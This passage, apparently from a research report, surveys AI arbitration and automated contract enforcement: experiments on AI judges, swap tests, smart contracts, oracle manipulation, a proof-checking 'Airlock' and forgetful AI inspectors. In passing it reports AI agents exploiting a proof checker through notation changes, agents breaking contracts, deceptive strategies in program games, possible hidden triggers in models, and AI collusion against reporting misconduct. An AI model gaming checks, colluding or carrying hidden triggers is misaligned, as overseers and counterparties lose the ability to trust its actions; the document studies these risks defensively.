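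The Quebec Superior Court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and said that an award might survive if the tool's role was minor or concerned a less important issue. It also relied heavily on what the parties had agreed to, and these parties had never agreed to a decision by a machine. Two firms that named an AI model in their contract could cite that reasoning in support of their choice.

They would still be taking a considerable risk. The judgment also cites public confidence and Canadian guidelines that forbid judges to delegate decisions to a computer program. In France, Mayer Brown notes, only a natural person may serve as an arbitrator. In England, a challenge to an award with invented citations could fail if the outcome would have been the same without them. Quebec's courts have since restricted judges' own use of generative AI (Global News, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot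 replace judges’ reasoning*, 2026). For now, anyone who expects to need a court's help should probably have a human arbitrator actually make the decision.

Courts may find it hard to police arbitrators' reliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect overreliance if the award contained no invented sources. As models make up fewer citations, the Quebec approach will mostly catch careless arbitrators, and others could sign a machine's decision without anyone knowing.

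### Do models follow the law or their sympathies?

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had already given to 61 American federal judges. In the case, a passenger suffers severe injuries in a car accident while her friend is driving. A court values her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law lets her recover all of it, but Kansas law caps the amount at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

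The researchers varied three things:

- If the case is in a Wyoming court, a firm rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. If it is in South Dakota, a looser standard selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived.
- The accident happens in Kansas and both people live in Nebraska, or the other way round.
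- Either the passenger or the driver is the more sympathetic person. One might be a paramedic, for example, and the other a drug dealer.

Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 each of the eight versions of the case 25 times and gave the same materials to seven other models.

| | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
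| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Neither the judges nor any of the models showed a statistically significant preference for the sympathetic party. That is encouraging, but a model can treat both parties equally and still decide cases wrongly. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where the two people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, regardless of which party was sympathetic. A routine upgrade from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-4.1 would therefore have cut the share of correct decisions from 90% to 50% without anyone trying to influence the result. Parties who name a model in a contract should specify the exact version.

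The comparison is probably too harsh on the judges. They had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, since it lets a court weigh several connections to each state. If they are right, some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate uses of discretion.

Many judges also seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%. They were more reluctant under South Dakota's loose standard than under Wyoming's firm rule. GPT-4o and both Llama models were also reluctant to apply the cap, but GPT-5 was not. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick also followed the law more often under the firm rule. Parties who want predictable decisions from an AI judge are better off writing firm rules, which also give an enforcer less discretion to sell for bribes.

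Legal scholars call this kind of strict rule-following formalism, and they disagree about whether it is a virtue. Legal realists hold that judges sometimes depart from the rules to avoid injustice, and that this makes the law better. Suppose a contract requires a seller to ship a bicycle by Friday and a flood closes the roads. A strict formalist would find the seller in breach, while most people would allow another day. But two rivals who negotiated every word probably want those words applied. They can write an exception for floods, and they have little reason to trust a foreign-built machine to decide what is just.

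### An older model and a war crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports an earlier experiment with GPT-4o, based on a real appeal at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had been convicted of aiding war crimes by supporting another army. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to show that he directed his support specifically at the crimes. Half of the runs included a precedent that supported upholding the conviction, and the other half included one that supported reversing it.

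The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. In earlier studies, Spamann and Klöhn had given the case to 31 federal judges and to a group of law students. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, with percentages calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

| | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
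|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent for upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent for upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent for reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent for reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Each row covers only a handful of judges, but their results differ greatly between the first two rows. When the precedent supported the conviction, judges were far more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, while GPT-4o treated the two defendants almost alike.

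When the precedent supported reversal, GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions, compared with about 60% for the students. Posner and Saran suggest that it may lean towards upholding whatever the lower court decided. Such a model would be a poor choice for hearing appeals, because it would tend to leave the first judge's mistakes uncorrected.

The experiment is weak evidence about national bias because the remorseful defendant was always the Croat. If GPT-4o slightly favoured Serbs and also slightly favoured remorseful defendants, the two preferences could cancel out. Separating them would require also testing a remorseful Serb and an unrepentant Croat. Two rival states would want the same comparison for their own nationals, using models built in each country.

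Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by telling it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. It still showed no significant preference for the sympathetic defendant, but the strong effect of precedent disappeared. Even someone with honest intentions who edits an AI judge's instructions may change its rulings in ways that are hard to predict.

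Both experiments tested only one of an enforcer's three jobs, applying the law to established facts. The judges and models never had to work out whether a witness was lying or a document was forged.

### The same case, a different verdict

An AI judge can also be inconsistent without favouring either side. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), whose study Posner and Saran summarise, asked several models which of two parties should win in a set of hypothetical legal disputes. Even with the randomness setting at zero, the models often gave different answers when asked the same question again, and some did so on as many as half of the questions.

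GPT-5 was much steadier in the car accident case, giving the right answer in all 200 runs. But that case was designed to have a clear answer, and the unstable models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5) were older. It is reasonable to expect newer models to be more consistent, and to worry more about close cases than clear ones.

Random verdicts become unfair when one side gets more attempts. If each run is a coin toss and a company can run the case up to three times, stopping when it wins, it will win 87.5% of the time. An operator could secretly do the same and publish only the verdict it liked. The agreement should fix the number of runs in advance.

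Taking a majority vote over many runs would make the result more predictable, but it can magnify a bias, as in the example of thirteen judges who each leaned slightly towards the richer state. If a model also favours the richer party in 55% of runs, and the runs are independent, a majority of 101 runs will favour that party about 84% of the time. Voting works well against random errors, but copies of one model are likely to share its leanings. This is a drawback of Finnveden and colleagues' idea of a vote among many copies of an AI system.

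Posner and Saran also cite work by Choi and by Waldon and colleagues, who found that models' answers to legal questions can change markedly when the question is phrased slightly differently. GPT-5 passed a limited check of this kind, with its score staying at 100% when the researchers told it that it was part of an experiment and asked it directly to consider sympathy.

That check doesn't show whether a party could sway a verdict by how it writes. Researchers wrote the briefs for both sides in the two experiments, so neither side was trying to exploit the model. A real company could test many drafts on a copy of the model and submit the most persuasive. Suppose differences in phrasing move the company's chance of winning a close case by about 5 percentage points in either direction (one standard deviation). The best of 50 drafts would then raise that chance from 50% to about 61%, an advantage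 that a customer who writes only one letter wouldn't have.

If both sides can test their drafts, the advantage should mostly cancel out. An AI arbitration service could help by offering everyone the same drafting tool, or by deciding from neutral summaries that both parties have approved. Some evidence supports having AI argue both sides. In another study that Posner and Saran cite, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o could accurately predict the outcomes of legal cases when it had AI-written arguments for each party.

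An AI judge might also be biased toward text that resembles its own. A party that drafted its brief with the same model as the judge would then have an edge over one that hired a human lawyer or used a rival company's model. The car accident and war crimes experiments can't reveal this bias, since people wrote all the briefs. Researchers could test for it by having several models rewrite both sides' briefs without changing the arguments, then checking whether the verdict depends on which model rewrote which brief.

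### Forethought's plan for cheap arbitration

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, contains the most detailed proposal for everyday AI arbitration. Contracts would include a standard clause that sends disputes to a neutral AI adjudicator, so that people could make many small deals they now avoid because a dispute would cost too much.

The adjudicator would read the contract, and the parties would confirm that it had understood the terms. If a dispute arose, it would collect documents and messages from connected platforms and interview both sides. It would then consider the dispute from several viewpoints, simulate a debate between them and explain its decision in detail. It could carry out the decision itself by releasing money from escrow. People would audit a sample of cases. A loser could pay a small fee for a deeper automated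 review or a larger fee to involve human auditors, and could eventually go to court.

Forethought says current models can already do basic versions of most of this. It lists three serious technical obstacles: judgement in high-stakes cases, conflicting evidence about real-world events, and neutrality. It says the full version would need "a level of fairness and neutrality which isn't attainable today". GPT-5's perfect score slightly weakens the first concern, at least where the law is clear, but not the other two.

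Parts of the design could also make neutrality harder. The adjudicator is supposed to decide what is "fairest", considering legal precedent, common-sense morality and each party's view. That gives it much more discretion than a judge who only applies agreed terms, so the parties have more to gain by influencing it. Rivals with different ideas of fairness would probably prefer an adjudicator limited to the agreed terms.

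Cheap appeals are another weak point. A deeper review is useful if it improves the decision, but if its outcome is closer to random, the party that can afford more reviews will win more often. Setting the fee as a share of each party's income, or allowing each side only one automated review, would reduce this advantage.

Forethought also suggests a small penalty for parties that submit fraudulent evidence or try to manipulate the system, but the penalty may have to be large. If the system catches a trick only one time in ten, deterring it requires a penalty of at least nine times what the trick is worth, by the same arithmetic as Becker and Stigler's condition for honest officials.

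Forethought's advice on where to start seems sound. It recommends low-stakes disputes and purely digital settings, where it is easier to establish what happened. It also suggests running an AI system alongside ordinary arbitration, with the human decision still binding. This would show how often the AI and the arbitrator disagree, and whether one kind of party tends to do better under the AI, though someone would still have to work out which decision was right.

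### What a swap test can catch

The most direct way to check for bias is a swap test, in which the parties' names are exchanged and the facts stay the same. Another version switches the order of the two briefs. Each version catches only certain problems, but neither requires anyone to know the right answer, which is especially useful in close cases where experts disagree.

| Problem with the model | Do swapped names reveal it? | Do swapped briefs reveal it? | Does an answer key reveal it? |
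|---|---|---|---|
| It favours one party or nationality | Yes | No | Yes |
| It favours whichever brief comes first | No | Yes | Yes |
| It favours claimants over defendants | No | No | Yes |
| It misreads a clause in the same way for everyone | No | No | Yes |

The third row matters most when the parties always have the same roles. In disputes between a company and its customers, the company may nearly always be the defendant. A model biased against caps on damages would then rule against the company too often, but it would still pass a test that only swapped names. GPT-4.1's mistake about which state's law to apply belongs in the fourth row.

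The car accident experiment had an answer key, so it also offers some evidence about the other rows. The driver's lawyers always argued for Kansas law and the passenger's for Nebraska law, and each side was right in half of the versions. If GPT-5 had strongly preferred one role, or one of the two briefs because of its position, it would have made mistakes. It made none, so a strong preference of either kind is unlikely. GPT-5 could still have a weak preference, because that would change the result only when the arguments were nearly balanced, and this case had a clear answer.

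The number of disputes tested matters more than the number of runs. When a model makes no mistakes in 200 independent runs, its true error rate on those cases is probably below about 1.5%. But all 200 runs used variations of a single dispute, and Posner and Saran agree with critics that repeating runs is more like asking one person many times than asking many people. The result is much weaker evidence of how GPT-5 would handle a steel contract or a weapons ban.

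Inconsistent verdicts can also hide a bias. Suppose firms A and B test a model on 1,000 disputes, running each one twice with the names exchanged. In 100 of the disputes, the same firm wins both times. If this is only random inconsistency, each firm should win about 50 of those pairs, give or take 10. A split of 58 to 42 in favour of A could then be chance or a real bias, and the firms would need to test more disputes to find out. Even a tiny bias could be worth a lot of money to an insurer with millions of customers. Two states that expect only one decisive ruling would worry instead about how the model would behave in that particular case, which they can't reliably predict from a good average.

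Swapping names is also harder than it sounds. If a file describes the missiles, coastline and alliances of two well-known countries, a model can probably tell which is which even if the file renames them. Gui and Toubia (2025), whom Posner and Saran cite, warn of another problem. Models fill in missing context, so changing one detail may change others that the researcher meant to keep fixed. If a verdict changes when a German shipping firm becomes a Brazilian one, the model might be biased, or it might have assumed different public holidays and therefore a different deadline. Testers can reduce this problem by stating such details in the file.

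A swap test can only find favouritism that appears in the cases people choose to test. A model could treat both sides alike in thousands of ordinary disputes but favour one when the stakes are unusually high or a particular phrase appears. This could happen by accident, if the training text contained few such cases, or because someone had tampered with the model. Testers who don't know what triggers the favouritism could swap names in many cases without finding it.

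## Can software that neither side controls enforce a contract?

A trigger can stay hidden in an AI model because nobody can read the model's rules line by line. Ordinary software is easier to inspect, so two parties could agree on a program, check it, and let it carry out their deal. The theory is over twenty years old, and people have since trusted such programs with billions of dollars.

### Programs that read each other

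In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who each give a computer a program instead of choosing a move themselves. Each program can read the other's text before choosing a move. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they both cheat, but if only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets 0. If they play only once, each does best by cheating.

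Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and cheats otherwise. The texts match, so both players get 2. A player who submits anything else faces a cheating opponent and gets at most 1, so neither wants to switch. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can also sustain outcomes in other games, as long as each player gets at least as much as that player could secure if all the others tried to punish them.

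Matching text is a fragile test, because two programs that behave identically but differ by one space would cheat each other. Later researchers designed a program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It looks for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cheats if it finds none. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, rather than getting stuck waiting for each other.

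*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts this theory into a form that a computer can check and extends it to programs that have only partial information about each other. In the experiments, programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. The researchers treat this as a danger as well as a benefit, because it could also help AI systems collude when they are supposed to report each other's misconduct.

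Someone can also read a program without understanding it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for such games, and some deceptive strategies emerged.

The theory also assumes an enforcer. Someone has to show each player the program that the other really submitted, run that same program, and make sure the chosen moves happen. In Tennenholtz's model, the computer only selects the moves, and he assumes that the players make them.

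### AI agents with and without binding contracts

Today's AI agents often break promises that nobody enforces. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks of changing prices, spoiled food and lost deliveries. The agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16–90% of runs, and still did so when the contracts were easy to fulfil. Telling the agents not to break contracts, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, cut the rate to 2.8–13.1%, but the agents also earned significantly less.

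*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies by having six AI models play four games in which each player is tempted to cheat. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone cheats, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past behaviour | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
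| A mediator that plays for anyone who delegates to it | 0.70 |
| A contract with automatic payments | 0.80 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a contract might make a lone cheater pay the other player 2. Cheating a cooperative partner would then earn 1 instead of 3, and a player would earn more by cooperating whatever the other did. The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common, contracts and mediators both led to almost full cooperation.

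The experiment's own software made the payments, and no player could bribe it. The scores therefore measure how much AI agents gain from a reliable enforcer, but provide no evidence about whether a real one would stay reliable.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares different ways of writing a contract. Two agents had to cross a board of coloured squares and often needed chips that only the other had. In one version, an AI judge turned their agreement into a short piece of structured text, both agents approved it, and the game transferred the chips automatically. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the proposed move.

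Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could improve on ordinary trading. Structured contracts also look harder to capture than those in ordinary language, because the agents can reject a bad translation before either has anything to lose. When a contract is in ordinary language, the judge makes a new decision at every turn, often after one agent has already handed over its share.

### The DAO and the people above the code

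A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. The program can hold money and release it automatically when certain conditions are met. In principle, neither party can stop the payment, and neither has to trust the other.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran on smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 it raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Its terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language. That June, someone noticed that the code paid out withdrawals before updating the account's balance. They asked for the money again before each update and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth over $50 million.

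The code kept the stolen ether frozen for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's community time to argue about what to do. In July, most of the network adopted new software that rewrote the ledger and moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority kept using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic.

The network departed from the agreed terms in the investors' favour, which is capture in the sense used here, even though most people would call the withdrawal a theft and returning the money was probably fair. The DAO held roughly 14% of all ether, so many of the people deciding had money at stake. Rewriting the ledger took the cooperation of most of the network, so it is an unlikely way to settle a small dispute but a more realistic threat when a contract is large enough for the whole network to care who wins.

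The people who run a blockchain can also profit without rewriting anything. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how whoever puts transactions in order can see what others are about to do and insert a transaction of their own. The paper compares this to a dishonest auctioneer. Suppose the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, and the bids are 100 and 60. An auctioneer who sees both can add a fake bid of 99, so the winner pays 99 instead of 60 even though the auction still follows its payment rule exactly.

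### When the oracle becomes the target

A smart contract can hold the buyer's 100 for a bicycle, but it can't detect whether the bicycle arrived. It has to rely on an oracle, a source of data about events in the outside world. If the contract itself is hard to change, the oracle is the obvious target for an attack.

Polymarket, a site where people bet on world events, sends many disputed outcomes to a vote among holders of a crypto token called UMA. More tokens mean more votes, and the system rewards those who vote with the majority. In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in bets asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. The vote settled it as "yes", although the two governments had signed nothing. One large holder reportedly cast about 5 million tokens, a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its clarification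 of the rules but gave no refunds.

UMA's main protection is that its voters would lose money if people stopped trusting the oracle and the token's price fell. This is Becker and Stigler's remedy, with the token in place of a salary. To see when it fails, suppose honest voters hold tokens worth 20 million, and a gambler stands to win 30 million from a false result. The gambler can buy slightly more than 20 million in tokens, outvote everyone else, and sell the tokens afterwards. If the scandal halves their price, the gambler loses about 10 million on the tokens but still makes a net profit of about 20 million.

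Rewarding the majority is meant to encourage honest votes, since each voter expects the others to be honest. But if everyone knows that a large holder is about to vote for a false result, the safest choice is to vote the same way.

Some disputes have no clear answer for an oracle to report. Later in 2025, Polymarket users bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He appeared in a dark jacket and matching trousers that several news outlets called a suit, and the token holders settled the market as "no". Some users accused the token holders of having bets of their own, but even a token holder with no money at stake would have had to decide what counts as a suit.

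### A proof before every action

Most smart contracts control assets on a ledger. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system meant to enforce agreements automatically when AI agents act in the outside world, where they book hotels, send documents and spend money. Before each action, the agent must prove that the action complies with the contract. The system doesn't try to judge whether the agent is honest.

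In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which might favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. The contract has these terms:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
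- The agency earns a separate 300 euros once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa.
- If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the 300 euros go back to the family.

A system called the Airlock enforces the contract. It holds the passport and keeps the 300 euros in escrow. The agent runs inside it and can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools, which let it rate hotels, book them, download mail, send the passport and collect the payment. The Airlock's code is public. Before signing, both parties use remote attestation, a signed statement from a computer chip, to check which software is running. Secure chips have weaknesses, but if the check works, who owns the computer matters much less.

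Every action then follows the same steps:

1. The agent requests an action and attaches a proof.
2. The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove.
3. A small program checks whether the proof is valid.
4. If it is, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.

Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, much as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it. The agent, which nobody trusts, finds the proof, so the checker that everybody has to trust can stay small.

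### What the agent has to prove

Ciliberto and colleagues use the term "obligation" for the statement that must be proved. It covers every situation that fits what the agent can see and complies with the contract. In each of these situations, the action must have at least one possible result, and everything that could happen during the action must also comply with the contract.

In symbols, let *s* be a possible state of affairs, including the money committed so far, the hotel ratings and who has received the passport. Let *v* be what the agent can see, and let *C*(*s*) mean that *s* satisfies the contract. Each tool comes with a model of what it might do. Write *D*(*s*, *s′*) if, according to that model, an action that starts in *s* could pass through or end in *s′*. The obligation is then:

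for every *s* with View(*s*) = *v* and *C*(*s*): ∃*s′* *D*(*s*, *s′*), and ∀*s′* (*D*(*s*, *s′*) ⇒ *C*(*s′*)).

Here *s* covers only states in which the contract is still running, ∃ means "there is at least one" and ∀ means "for every".

Suppose the agent has spent nothing and wants to book Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros. The booking may fail, leaving 0 euros committed, or succeed, leaving 900. Both results comply, so the agent can prove the obligation. If it then tries to book a second night for 1,200 euros, the total could reach 2,100, so the obligation is false and no valid proof exists. Two more nights at 500 euros each would bring the total to 1,900, which is allowed. A simple rule of at most 600 euros a night would also have protected the budget, but it would have ruled out this trip.

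The words "for every *s*" matter when the agent can't see everything. If it knew only that between 800 and 1,000 euros had been committed, it would have to prove that the next booking was affordable even if the true figure was 1,000.

Requiring at least one possible result stops the agent from taking actions whose effects nobody has described. If a tool's model listed no results for an action, "every result complies" would automatically be true. In the contract, this requirement also controls when the agency is paid. The model for collecting the 300 euros has no results unless the trip is booked and the visa granted, so the agent has to prove both before the agency can collect the money. After that, the family can't withhold it.

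Prices and bookings may change while the agent is working on a proof. The Airlock therefore runs a control routine between the agent's actions, and the proof must remain valid after a stated number of runs. The routine also closes the contract and returns the escrow if time is running out.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a dishonest agent. It tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for one and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock has recorded the answer. Then a fraudulent email persuades the agent to send the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock also stops the agent from collecting the 300 euros before the visa arrives. It doesn't detect the commission or the fraud, but it blocks these actions because the agent can't prove that they comply.

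### What is proved, and what is assumed

The main theorem is that the contract's clauses hold from its start until it closes, whatever requests or proofs the agent submits. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. Ciliberto and colleagues have also written the theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

These guarantees hold for any agent, including one with a hidden trigger, because an agent that turns hostile inside the Airlock still needs a valid proof before it can act. They don't ensure that the family gets its trip, though. If the agent can't find the proofs it needs, it will do nothing, and the family will get its 300 euros back.

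All of this rests on assumptions about everything except the agent.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs of the right statement | The agent redefines a symbol, so that the checker tests something trivial |
| The models cover everything the tools might do | A booking tool makes a second reservation that its model left out |
| The Airlock's records match the world | A hotel cancels a room that the records still show as booked |
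| The agent has no other way to act | The agent has a copy of the family's credit card |
| The Airlock runs as designed | The host pauses the computer until the deadline has passed |
| The clauses express what the parties want | The agent books a trip that complies but is useless |

Ciliberto and colleagues report that AI agents have already exploited the checker's weakness, using changes of notation in a system for submitting Lean proofs. To prevent this, they have the Airlock write the statement itself, in a form that the agent's notation can't affect.

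Keeping the records in line with actual spending also takes some care. Suppose the Airlock has recorded commitments of 1,900 euros, and the payment company charges an unexpected fee of 150. The family has now spent 2,050, but the records still show spending within the budget. The researchers suggest paying with single-use virtual cards that have fixed limits, and recording each limit before issuing the card. The family then stays within budget if the payment company respects the limits.

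One recommendation is to list every assumption before signing, along with who answers for it. The list is useful because it shows the parties exactly whom they are trusting, but it also shows an attacker whom to bribe. The payment company, the computer's host and the author of the tool models could each undermine the contract without tampering with the agent.

Isolation is the hardest assumption to carry over to larger agreements. An agency can run its booking agent in a sealed environment, but a company can't put all its staff in one, and no state would put its army in one. The Airlock can bind the software a party uses for a deal, but the party can still act outside the Airlock. The paper also covers only one agent under one contract, and its proposals for practical use still need testing.

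### The expert whose verdict counts as true

For questions that no formula can settle, such as whether a hotel is pleasant, the parties appoint an expert when they sign the contract. The expert could be a particular AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. Its verdict counts as true under the contract. If the contract requires a rating of at least 7, a valid proof shows that the hotel has that recorded rating, but the hotel itself could still be unpleasant.

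Hotel Belvedere can't bribe the Airlock, but Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that someone could write a hotel's description to win a favourable verdict. Asking again with the same evidence doesn't help, but the hotel could keep submitting new photos until it gets a 7. The researchers suggest testing the expert on borderline and misleading cases, specifying what evidence it sees, and limiting repeat attempts. They don't claim to know how well these measures would work, and any bias in the AI model would remain.

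In the travel contract, a captured expert could put the family in a bad hotel, but it couldn't raise the budget or send the passport to a stranger, because those clauses don't depend on its opinion. Parties can reduce the value of capturing an expert by using one only for clauses that need one.

That won't help much with some agreements. If a client promises to pay a builder for "competent work", nearly the whole payment depends on somebody's opinion of the work. An expert who decides whether the work was competent is effectively the judge, and the proofs only guarantee that the Airlock will carry out the verdict.

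### Gaps in the wording

A contract that the Airlock enforces perfectly could also let the family down. The formal terms require a room for each of the three nights but don't require the rooms to be in the same city. An agent could book rooms in three towns hundreds of kilometres apart and still collect the 300 euros. If the agent books non-refundable rooms and the consulate then refuses the visa, the family would get its escrow back but might owe up to 2,000 euros for rooms it can't use.

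Economists call an agreement like this an incomplete contract, because it does not settle what should happen in some situations. Sajja and Zimmermann apply the term to contracts that leave several courses of action open and to contracts that unexpected events make impossible to fulfil. The AI agents in their experiment rarely planned for contingencies unless prompted, and in one of the more unpredictable settings, only three of nine pairs of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides.

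When a dispute exposes a gap in an ordinary contract, a judge can consider what the parties probably meant. Software that strictly follows the text lets whoever finds the gap first exploit it, as happened with the DAO. The parties could instead appoint an expert to interpret unclear terms, but that discretion would make the expert worth capturing.

Better drafting would leave fewer gaps. Ciliberto and colleagues propose AI "formalizers" that turn the parties' wishes into precise clauses, explain them in plain language, and look for results that comply with the clauses but nobody wants. A good formalizer would probably flag the trip to three towns. Templates that others have already reviewed would also help.

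A formalizer supplied by the agency might be less thorough about gaps that favour the agency, so each side should use its own. Even then, the agency would have an advantage, since it may have learned from earlier customers where the gaps are.

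## Could an AI inspector read secrets and report only whether a deal is kept?

The Airlock kept its own record of every booking in the travel contract, but in many other agreements the evidence of a breach is in one party's files, which that party may have honest reasons to keep private.

Suppose two AI companies would each gain 50 from a deal not to train models above a certain size. Inspectors who read every file would catch almost any breach, but they would also learn trade secrets. If a rival got those secrets, the company would lose 60, which is more than the deal is worth. A guided tour would reveal secrets worth only 5, but it would miss most breaches, which would make the deal worthless. So the companies sign nothing, even if both would have complied.

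States have the same worry, and Iraq's experience with UNSCOM shows that it can be justified. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as establishing facts about an AI system without compromising its security or exposing proprietary information.

### An inspector that forgets

An AI inspector might avoid this trade-off by reading everything and answering only the questions both sides had agreed on. The parties would then erase the AI so that it couldn't retain what it had read, as a human inspector would.

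In Forethought's sketch of such a service, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and specify the questions it should answer. The auditor reads all of the inspected organisation's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports its answers, how good its access was, and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead it. Both organisations receive the report, and then the auditor's servers delete the data. Forethought thinks the most useful versions are still technically difficult because they need very high reliability. It suggests starting with jobs such as confirming that a company's suppliers are ethical without naming them.

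According to Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, the model must retain nothing from one job to the next, and it must be trustworthy and good enough at the task. Fixed rules that the parties can check must also control what information goes in and comes out. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely. The regulator and the company agree on a model and a written question. The model then reads the company's code and can answer only "yes" or "no".

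An inspector with no memory can't notice that this year's records contradict last year's. The parties can get around this by keeping a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record but doesn't reveal what the record says. At the next inspection, the AI can check that the old records still match their hashes.

### Selling an invention without giving it away

Inventors face a similar problem. An investor who hears an idea may use it without paying, but few investors will pay for an idea they know nothing about. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that two AI agents negotiate inside a secure area of a computer chip. If they reach a deal, the investor gets the invention and the inventor gets the money. Otherwise the system deletes everything. This would replace non-disclosure agreements (NDAs).

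In their model, an invention is worth *ω* with the investor's help, and the inventor could earn a fraction *α* of that alone. Without protection, the investor can take whatever the inventor reveals, so the inventor reveals nothing and earns *αω*, while the investor earns nothing. Inside the secure area, the agents split the gain from cooperating equally, which gives a price of

*P* = *ω*(1 + *α*)/2.

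If an invention is worth 100 and the inventor could earn 40 alone, the price is 70. Each side is then 30 better off than without a deal.

The main theorem says that if the hardware is secure enough for the invention's value, the only equilibrium is for the inventor to reveal everything and the investor to pay this price. To work out how secure is enough, Stephenson and colleagues suppose that the parties split the secret among several hardware providers, *k* of whom would have to collude to read it. Let *p* be the chance of detecting each provider's breach, and *C* the penalty. Collusion doesn't pay as long as

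*ω* ≤ *kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)/(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With one provider, this is Becker and Stigler's condition for an honest official. Extra providers help because they have to share the proceeds, and any one of them might get the others caught. With a penalty of 10 million, the most valuable secret that the system can protect is:

| Providers that must collude | Chance of detection 0.1 | Chance of detection 0.5 |
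|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million | 10 million |
| 3 | 11 million | 210 million |
| 5 | 35 million | 1.55 billion |

An inventor with a more valuable idea can still reveal part of it. But the formula assumes that the risks of detection are independent and that somebody can punish the providers, and neither assumption is safe between rival states. A government that ordered five chip makers to cooperate could also shield them from punishment, so *C* might be close to zero.

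The inventor's agent also has to judge when it is safe to talk. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) gave ten language models this role and had another model score how much they revealed on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is unprotected | 0.30 |
| A written claim says it is secure | 0.45 |
| The same claim, and a hardware check passes | 0.47 |
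| The same claim, and a hardware check fails | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the hardware check failed, but three also revealed less when it passed than when they had only a written claim. The written claim, with nothing to support it, raised disclosure by almost half, so a dishonest buyer could persuade some models to reveal secrets. Ordinary software that releases the secret only after the hardware check succeeds would be safer.

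### Calculating without a trusted reader

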